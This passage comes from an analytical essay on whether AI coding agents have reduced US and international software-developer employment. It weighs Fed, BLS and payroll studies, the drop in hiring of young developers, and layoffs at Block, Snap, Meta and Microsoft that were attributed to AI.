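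A lot else changed in 2022. Interest rates rose from March, people spent less online as shops and restaurants reopened, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, adds remote work as a possible cause and points out that AI could do very little in 2022. Most of these changes should affect whole industries, so the method largely removes their effects.

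A tax change that year is harder to rule out because it affected coders directly. US firms could no longer immediately deduct the full cost of research and development, which usually includes developers' salaries. But the slowdown also appears in industries that rely less on coders, where the tax change probably mattered less, so tax is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The method also assumes that coders' share of each industry would otherwise have stayed the same, but that share was already changing before ChatGPT. Coder employment was growing about 1 point a year more slowly than predicted, and employment in the occupations least exposed to AI was lagging by 3.9 points. The estimate actually depends on such drifts continuing at the same pace. They did in the least exposed occupations, whose growth shows no clear change in the main analysis, which supports the view that something particular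 happened to coders. The size of the effect is less certain, because the slowdown fell from 3.2 points to 2.2 when Crane and Soto included coders themselves in each industry's growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method can't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses. This seems mistaken, because the household survey covers self-employed people and Crane and Soto never mention leaving them out. Crane and Soto scale the totals to match payroll figures, but this changes every occupation by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the estimate. A narrower version of the objection may be right, because an engineer who founds a company might describe the job as running a business and be counted as a manager.

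Even if AI did cause the slowdown, it may not have saved anyone any work. A firm that expects agents to do a job next year may leave the job unfilled this year, since hiring somebody and then dismissing them is expensive. Crane and Soto can't tell whether firms held back for this reason or because AI had already raised productivity.

### Why both sides can cite the study

The rival claim requires the number of engineers to fall, but the number of coders rose. Anyone worried about displacement can point out that growth slowed by about four fifths, from 4.9% to 1.0% in the Fed paper's raw figures. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* makes this point, though its headline reports a smaller slowdown than the raw figures show. Both readings are accurate, but the first compares the current number of coders with the number in 2022, while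 the second compares it with the number there would have been if growth had not slowed.

The second comparison leaves out part of AI's effect. Crane and Soto tested their method on bank tellers, whose number stayed roughly flat for decades after 1980. The method finds a severe loss because tellers became a much smaller share of bank staff as cash machines spread. It does not account for the machines' role in helping banks open more branches. Similarly, if AI makes software cheaper and software firms grow as a result, that growth raises the predicted number of coders and makes the shortfall look worse. The method can also understate AI's effect. If AI led firms to shed coders and everyone who works with them, the method would attribute the lost coding jobs to the industry rather than to AI.

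In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) concluded in July that the evidence from the wider economy fitted a period of investment in AI better than the start of broad displacement of workers. They would change their minds if hiring and layoffs in the groups most exposed to AI shifted for a sustained period.

### Official counts by occupation

The newest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), separate the occupations that Crane and Soto combine. The previous year's figures come from two sites that republish the Bureau's data, *Software Developers salary* and *Computer and mathematical occupations*.

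| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0% |
| Software testers | 199,800 | 186,740 | −6.5% |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1% |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11.0% |
| All four | 2,042,970 | 2,037,050 | −0.3% |

Employers added 33,000 software developers, but the other three occupations lost a total of 39,000 workers. Some of those workers may have kept the same job under a developer's title. Total employment in the four occupations barely changed, a weaker result than the growth in developers alone suggests. Developers' median pay rose by 2.2%, roughly in line with consumer prices.

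The survey is slow to show change because each year's estimate pools six rounds of answers collected over three years. Two consecutive estimates share four of those rounds, so the true changes in that year may have been larger. The survey also leaves out the self-employed. GitHub introduced its async agent in May 2025, the same month as the estimate, so the figures show almost nothing about the effect of delegating whole tasks.

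Bessen puts the number of US developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. That is growth of 5% to 6% a year, far faster than in the employer survey, and the total is some 800,000 higher than the survey's. One possible reason is that people call themselves software developers more readily than their employers do. Lemire (2026) notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. That comparison rules out a collapse, but because it spans the 2022 hiring boom, it can't show whether employment has risen or fallen since then.

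US employment in technology occupations later fell, by about 26,000 in July 2026, according to an analysis by the trade association CompTIA reported in CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Unemployment among technology workers still fell from 2.9% to 2.8%. CBINEWS infers that people who lose these jobs quickly find new ones. That may be true, but unemployment would also fall if programmers gave up looking for technology work and took other jobs, such as in warehouses. One month's change is also too noisy to establish a trend.

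### The rebound in job advertisements

Job advertisements show changes in hiring plans sooner than headcounts do. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that US advertisements for software developers had risen by almost 15% since Claude Code launched in late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Firms that expected coding agents to replace developers soon would be unlikely to advertise for more of them.

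However, the increase began from a very low level, because software advertisements had fallen by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Even after the rebound, they were 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while advertisements for all jobs were back at their early-2020 level.

It is also hard to say what agents contributed. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored" but doesn't claim a causal link. Occupations more exposed to AI lost the most advertisements between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally recovered the most in the final year of that period. Agents may have turned AI from a threat to these jobs into a reason to hire. Or these occupations may have recovered the most simply because they had fallen the furthest.

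Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% (some jobs are in both groups). Firms apparently want people who can direct agents and judge their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though this demand does little to help new graduates.

The rebound was already slowing when Indeed Hiring Lab described it. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* puts the index at 71 at the end of February 2026, relative to 100 in February 2020. Indeed's percentages imply about 63 a year earlier and 72.5 by early summer. Advertisements rose by roughly 12% in the year to February 2026 and about 2% in the next few months.

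### The stall in late 2026

By November, demand for engineers at technology companies had almost stopped growing. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, tracked openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% during 2024, 15% during 2025 and 2.5% in the latest year. There were fewer open engineering roles in November than in March.

Actual hiring has been weak for much longer. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky infers that good engineers are getting harder to find. But the figure for openings is worldwide and the figure for hires is American, so recruitment abroad could explain some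 of the gap. Companies may also be leaving advertisements up while they wait for an exceptional candidate or a more certain budget.

Openings for product managers, whose main job is to decide what a product should do, have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Product managers now account for 21% of hires across five core product roles, up from 16% in 2021. This fits the idea that AI raises the value of deciding what to build, but it also suggests that firms won't necessarily employ engineers to do it.

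A weak US job market may explain part of the stall. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. But Rachitsky found that the technology job market as a whole was still growing fast, mostly outside software, so general weakness may not be the full explanation. Openings for technology recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, which is an encouraging sign for engineers. Companies rarely hire recruiters unless they plan to hire other people, though many of those people may not be engineers.

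Hiring can fall by more than half while employment keeps growing, as long as fewer people leave. Suppose a company with 100 engineers loses 20 and hires 25 in 2022, then loses 8 and hires 10 in 2026. Its hiring has fallen by 60%, but the team grows in both years. Job advertisements are an even less reliable guide to employment, because one advertisement may represent five jobs or none, and a job that goes to somebody's former colleague may never be advertised.

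Headcounts leave out the people who would otherwise have been hired, and they don't show whether a company's engineers still write code or now supervise AI agents all day.

### Outside the United States

Demand for developers also rose outside the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job advertisements was rising in most of the large, rich economies it examined, with Germany and France the exceptions. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries, which may have adopted agents earlier. But software's share can rise even if the number of software advertisements doesn't, if other advertisements fall faster.

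Denmark has much better data on individuals, because researchers there can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who did and didn't use chatbots, and between those whose employers did and didn't encourage chatbot use. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time on average, which left employers little to turn into shorter hours or higher pay.

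The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours much by 2024, but weak evidence about agents, which can take over whole tasks and hardly existed then. It also compares users with other workers, so it would miss any effect that was the same for both groups, such as every Danish software firm hiring fewer people in response to ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard's follow-up study found that AI had changed people's tasks and that users were more likely to switch occupations, but still found no net effect on pay or hours. RFBerlin's summary of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, quotes Humlum's warning that headline employment and wage figures will not show the transformation already under way. He may be right, but if so, those figures also can't show where the transformation is heading.

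Firms that write software under contract may be more exposed than others, because their clients can use agents to do some of the work themselves. About a third of US coders work in this industry. Its total employment grew by 3.3% a year before the pandemic and has shrunk by about 1.3% a year since ChatGPT's release. But coder employment, relative to that of other staff, fared better in this industry than elsewhere. Crane and Soto's estimate of the slowdown specific to coders rose from 3.2 points to 4.3 when they excluded the industry.

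India's software services firms sell the same kind of work to clients abroad, and Crane and Soto leave open whether offshore providers are more vulnerable. US employment figures could be misleading on this question. If an American bank ends a contract with a firm in Bengaluru and has five of its own engineers do the work with AI agents, fifty people in India may lose their project while US employment of software engineers stays the same or rises.

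## Employment of young developers

Total employment can hold up while one group of engineers does badly, and the youngest have done worst. The main US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's anonymised records to follow full-time employees by age and occupation. The paper's August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, up to June 2026.

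The data show no economy-wide displacement. Employment at the firms studied has grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers.

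### What the 19% measures

Exposure here means how far a language model could take on an occupation's tasks, as rated by GPT-4. Developers, accountants and receptionists are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and plumbers and cleaners are in the least exposed fifth. If employment of young people in November 2022 is set to 100 for each group, by June 2026 it was 89 in the two most exposed fifths and 110 in the other three, which makes it 19% lower in the more exposed group.

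This measure can count the same person twice. A graduate who can't find work as a developer and becomes a physical therapist's assistant is missing from the 89 and adds to the 110. The 11% fall in exposed occupations avoids this double counting, but it leaves out any growth those occupations would otherwise have had.

Measured in the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by less than the headlines suggest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%, but both figures were adjusted for conditions at each firm.

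None of these figures is specific to developers, and leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the results. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Broken Rung* (2026) reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. The figure is second-hand, as the report attributes it to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list software development among the occupations where young workers' employment has declined substantially.

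Young developers who have jobs haven't lost pay. Their base pay at first rose somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference has since shrunk. Firms may have cut back mainly on their lowest-paid recruits, which would raise average pay even if nobody's own pay went up.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

A firm in trouble may stop hiring altogether. If such firms employ many young people in exposed jobs, a gap unrelated to AI will appear. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare young workers in different jobs at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts its young developers and its young security guards by 10% each, this comparison shows no gap, but if it cuts the developers by 15% and the guards by 5%, the comparison shows a gap of 10 percentage points.

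This result has weakened. The table gives the decline in log points, which are close to percentages at this size:

| Version of the study | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11.7 (p = 0.02) | 10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, same selection of firms | 5.3 (p = 0.26) | 12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, nearly all firms | 6.8 (p = 0.03) | 11.3 (p = 0.003) |

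Developers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, where the estimate roughly halved after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. The earlier estimate therefore depended partly on how they processed the data. The comparison still suggests a decline, but one much smaller than 19%. It may understate the decline, because it ignores any effect of AI that leads a firm to hire fewer young people across all occupations.

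### Jobs that AI automates and jobs that it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked more directly for AI's role in this by using Anthropic's published data on what people ask its model, Claude, to do. Asking Claude to fix a faulty script is automating a task, while asking it to check the logic of a database query the user has already written is getting help with one.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of AI to automate work. It was about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and differed little among older workers. Using AI to assist workers was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers in their forties, but had no clear relation to young workers' employment. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

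This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hit the jobs that people automate with Claude, or spare the older people who do them. But the automation label fits software badly. The data may count a code repair that a developer asks Claude to make as automation, even if the developer carefully reviews the result and is still in control of the work.

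Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers suffer most because AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and manuals. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. The model's instructions listed programming as codified and decision-making as tacit, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between executing and deciding.

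Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but this relation is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, and this relation remains significant after the same adjustment.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

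In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet reject AI as the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their objection about timing is serious. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in employment that the first version of the payroll study found among young developers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, when few firms could have rebuilt their work around a chatbot.

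They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members because no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. In the advertisements that Iscenko and Curto Millet studied, junior and senior vacancies had fallen roughly in parallel.

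In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, conceded part of the point about timing. When they compare workers within firms, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, so they think that other causes explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they found that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Their August revision tests several explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths (the 95% confidence intervals follow from its standard errors):

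| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, although the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education changes it much more. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But adjusting for degrees may also remove some of AI's own effect, if AI is best at what degrees teach. The effects of education and AI are hard to separate in these data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.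 Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

Over-hiring in the pandemic explains less than half of the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Relative to employment in the least exposed occupations, it had risen 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. The first 13 points or so of the fall brought it back to its 2018 and 2019 level in late 2022, where a correction for over-hiring should have stopped.

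Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring in 2022 would also have widened the gap until 2026. If an occupation that used to hire a hundred 22-year-olds a year permanently cuts this to 80, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 380 in the first year and reaches 320 only after four years. Something must have kept hiring low after interest rates came down, and AI is a plausible candidate, but its effect on hiring needn't have grown.

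The gap may also be larger at ADP's clients than elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records and 2 points in a much broader Census Bureau survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the broad sector that includes software firms, the two sources give similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. The payroll study is therefore probably a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

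*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three economists' summary of the August revision, says they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. That seems right, because there is strong evidence that young people are losing ground in software but only moderate evidence that AI is the main reason.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to compare firms that use it with firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, did this with the online CVs of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms (3.7%) had done so. These firms were large and held about 16% of the jobs.

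Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms followed parallel trends until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than it would have been if it had followed the other firms' trend. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Adopters hired fewer juniors, but the juniors they already employed became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

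The job advertisements fit the idea that AI took over junior tasks. After 2023, companies that adopted AI increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for juniors, but not from those for seniors. They didn't add senior tasks to junior jobs, though this would be expected if AI let beginners do more advanced work, as its supporters often hope.

The fall began in early 2023, so the objection about timing applies here too. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do soon. If the firms were too optimistic, the fall may be temporary. Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that happened to matter after 2022, though Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopters is unusually sensitive to interest rates.

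Other studies find little or no effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which also uses online profiles and job advertisements and finds that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after adjusting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll records, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring, and remote work no longer did. One of the data sets must be misleading on this point, and it isn't clear which. Employment of young workers also declined in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces there and showed that AI wasn't causing the decline, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet.

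### How routine code trained engineers

The United Nations University points out that entry-level workers have long produced immediately useful work while gaining tacit knowledge. In software, the same tasks did both. A junior developer at a payroll company might spend a day finding out why some payslips round overtime incorrectly. The company gets the error fixed, and the developer learns how overtime works, which colleague understands the tax rules, and why the team is afraid to change a certain file.

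An agent can make the repair without anybody learning those things. Agents also raise the net cost of training juniors. Suppose a junior earns $90,000 a year and makes repairs worth $70,000. Two years of training then cost the company $40,000. If an agent can do most of that work, so that the junior adds only $20,000 a year, the cost rises to $140,000. The junior may then leave for a competitor, which gets a trained engineer without paying for the training. Each company therefore has a reason to let others train juniors, even though all of them will need experienced engineers later.

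Fixing small faults never taught juniors everything they needed, however. The engineer Brooker (2026) describes experienced engineers' work as spanning customers, economics, people and technology, and says that careers most often stall when an engineer fails to deal with one of these. A junior who spends less time on rounding errors could spend more of it with the payroll manager, working out what the program should do. Firms would have to arrange this deliberately, since it no longer happens as part of fixing faults. The trials of learning with AI suggest that juniors would also have to work to understand the code that agents write for them.

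### Whether experienced engineers will run short

If firms keep hiring a fifth fewer juniors for ten years, they will eventually have about a fifth fewer engineers with up to ten years' experience. If agents can by then decide what to build and verify the result, nobody will need the missing engineers. The worry about training therefore makes most sense to people who accept the normal-technology view and expect human judgement to stay scarce.

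Markets would correct a shortage, but slowly. Pay for experienced engineers would rise, and training juniors would become worthwhile again. Those juniors would still need years of practice before they could take responsibility for a payroll system. Until then, firms would have to manage with the engineers they had, probably by doing less checking.

If predictions of mass replacement discourage students from studying computer science and then prove wrong, they could help cause a shortage of engineers or make one worse. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and might be a senior engineer by the late 2030s.

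There are few signs that firms are hiring more junior developers. Across all occupations worldwide, the consultancy PwC counted about 11 million early-career job advertisements in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). However, the firms most exposed to AI appear to be filling a smaller share of their new jobs with beginners. Indeed's figures showed that senior roles made up most of the recent growth in US software job advertisements.

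### Whether this contradicts the normal-technology view

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a second essay on why healthy total demand won't protect everyone. They said that engineers' prospects would depend on their seniority, their location, the type of firm they work for, and how quickly they adapt. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, likewise finds that the developers who benefit from AI tend to be senior and to live in the Global North. In his July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan predicted that future jobs will be radically different. The fall in employment among beginners, while total employment holds up, is consistent with these claims.

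The employment gap for young developers fits less well with the claim that AI doesn't replace engineers. The claim may be true of engineers who decide what to build and deliver the result, but juniors mostly did the execution, and if AI caused even half of the gap, it has replaced some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs are the wrong measure, citing research showing that AI acts through "slower hiring rather than increased separations." The phrase matches the abstract of Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, where it describes a fall in junior employment. This evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on layoffs, but it also suggests that AI can reduce demand for junior workers without layoffs.

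"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's large effects will take decades because firms reorganise slowly, but junior hiring may have responded within a year or two, which would be hard to reconcile with that prediction. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation would resolve the conflict, because a firm can stop recruiting without reorganising.

A decline that spread to older engineers would be a much more serious problem for the view. In the payroll study's larger sample, employment in the most exposed fifth has fallen behind the least exposed by 7 points among people aged 26 to 30 and by 3 points among those aged 31 to 34. The 3-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Some decline at these ages is bound to happen as the smaller groups of recent recruits grow older. But if firms also began to hire fewer engineers in their thirties and forties, ageing couldn't explain the drop,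 and experience in deciding and delivering would no longer seem to protect engineers much.

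## Layoffs and other company cases

A firm can hire fewer juniors without telling anyone, but it has to give a reason for laying off thousands of people, and in 2026 the reason was often AI. Narayanan and Kapoor investigated such stories for *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* and report that none of those about software engineers held up. They use the term "AI washing" for when a company blames AI for cuts that have other causes, and they give Block, Snap and Intuit as examples. A later case, at Meta, is harder to dismiss.

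### Block, Snap and Intuit

In February, Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI had changed how to run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block's gross profit for the previous quarter was $2.87 billion, up 24% (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but its share price had lagged and it had been restructuring since 2024 (Mason, *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet*). Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) had reported that Block was cutting up to 10% of its staff to improve efficiency. AI can't have improved enough in that time to explain the difference, though Block may have been preparing the larger cut all along.

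Amrita Ahuja, who runs Block's finances and operations, made the best case that AI caused the layoffs. She told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that AI tools had raised developers' productivity by 40% since September. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as everyone else, that gain doesn't make up for the lost engineers. Six of every ten would remain, and at 1.4 times their earlier output they would do the work of 8.4.

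Ahuja responded to claims of over-hiring by saying that gross profit per employee had risen from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The projected doubling comes mostly from cutting staff. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, and 18% more profit divided among 40% fewer people is almost exactly twice as much per person. The $2 million figure would be evidence about AI only if Block met its target with the smaller staff. The earlier rise is real, but half of it had happened by 2024, before the late-2025 models that Dorsey credits.

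Dorsey admitted that Block overhired during the pandemic, when its headcount more than tripled. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and turned down an offer of a 75% raise to stay. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also cut people in AI-focused roles, although Ahuja expected to keep hiring AI-focused engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Block was under massive financial pressure, which seems inconsistent with its profits. A weak share price is a better-supported motive, and the shares rose by more than 20% before trading opened the day after Block announced the cuts.

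Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had just campaigned for lower costs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that about 150 of the jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to AI should fall on programmers throughout the company. But this doesn't explain the other 850 or so cuts. The investor's campaign may explain why Snap cut costs when it did, but AI may still have made the cuts easier to manage.

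Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that mainly involved coordination. Coding agents don't do those jobs. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this chief executive's word while doubting the other two chief executives, and a company with new AI partners has reasons not to tell its staff that AI is taking their jobs.

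None of the three cases shows agents replacing engineers on a large scale. But "AI washing" may be the wrong name for the layoffs at Block. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and don't see the 90% of the work that remains. If Dorsey made that mistake, his expectations of AI did cause some of the layoffs, and he wasn't using it as an excuse.

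### Meta's plan to shrink teams by 60%

Meta comes closest to the displacement account, because its leaders planned the cuts around AI from the start. The company was reporting record revenue and profits, so it had no financial emergency to hide. In January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, whose details Reuters revealed in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by smaller teams. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, many teams would shrink by 60% through layoffs and transfers in two waves, in May and November. Meta told Reuters that the 60% was a scenario for particular units, not a plan to dismiss 60% of its staff.

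Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for further layoffs in November. Meta still dismissed about 10% of its employees the next day. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributes the reversal to agents that did less than Meta had hoped, a problem that better models could fix. The Reuters investigation also describes an open revolt by employees, who objected in particular to software that would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents. Better models would not have calmed these employees and might have alarmed them more.

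Internal figures show how far the plan was from working. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), which summarises the investigation, gives these changes over a year:

| Measure at Meta | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes to the company's code | +220% |
| New or updated features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | +40% |
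| Time employees spent fixing such problems | +70% |

A team that loses 60% of its people can keep up only if those who remain do 2.5 times as much. The number of features rose to 1.36 times its earlier level. If the number of engineers stayed about the same during that rise, Meta could produce as many features as before with roughly a quarter fewer people. The reduction would be somewhat smaller after allowing for the extra repairs. The gain was therefore much too small for Project OT, but big enough to threaten a lot of jobs if Meta didn't want more features.

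The rise in incidents is less serious than it looks because the number of features rose about as fast. Each feature carried roughly the same risk of an incident as before, though it took about a quarter more repair time.

The GitHub records mostly cover public projects, but Meta's figures show that inside a large company, too, most of the extra code didn't become extra features. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and also found that gains in coding productivity did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

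Some of Meta's teams did shrink by 30% to 40%, and they struggled with their workloads. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether agents can make up for missing engineers, but it was a poor test because Meta made other changes at around the same time. It moved another 20% to 30% of the engineers in its product and infrastructure teams to labelling data for AI training. Also, some of those who left were the only people who knew important systems well. A company that cut more slowly, kept those people and used the agents of late 2026 might do better.

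### Paying for AI by cutting staff

Several other software layoffs since June have involved AI, but mostly because of what companies are spending on it. In July, Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts, about 2.1% of its staff, many of them in its Xbox games business. In October it offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 people, or 27% of its workforce, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). Many of them will refuse. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, links the company's staff reductions to the billions it is spending on AI data centres.

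An engineer who is laid off so that the employer can buy more computer chips has lost the job because of AI, even if no agent could do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, made this point in April when he said that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" is going to it. The normal-technology view doesn't rule out such losses, since it concerns what AI can take over. Unlike losses to a capable agent, they could also reverse if spending on data centres fell.

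There is less evidence about other cases. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) lists October cuts at eBay, Netflix and the games company Electronic Arts. In November the German software company SAP was reportedly considering 10,000 job cuts, according to *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (Sandle, 2026). Sandle also cites research that links almost half of the year's technology job cuts to AI "adoption and investment". That phrase covers layoffs made to pay for chips as well as layoffs at companies whose agents write their code, so the share of cuts in which agents replaced workers could be far lower.

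### Why the counts disagree

No government agency counts the jobs lost to AI, as International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) points out. Other counts range from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI or automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso, the coffee company, had done so. Harvard Business Review surveyed more than 1,000 executives worldwide about cuts they had already made. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the reasons US employers announce for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the firm's latest totals. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) describes a similar count kept by the bank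 Goldman Sachs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers in New York layoff notices that named AI or automation, to late May 2026 | 46 of about 25,000 (0.2%) |
| Executives who had made large cuts because of AI in use | 2% |
| Executives who had made large cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Announced US job cuts that employers linked to AI, January to November 2026 (Challenger) | 142,393 (21%) |
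| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 208,000 |

The two 21% figures are unrelated, since one is a share of executives and the other is a share of announced cuts.

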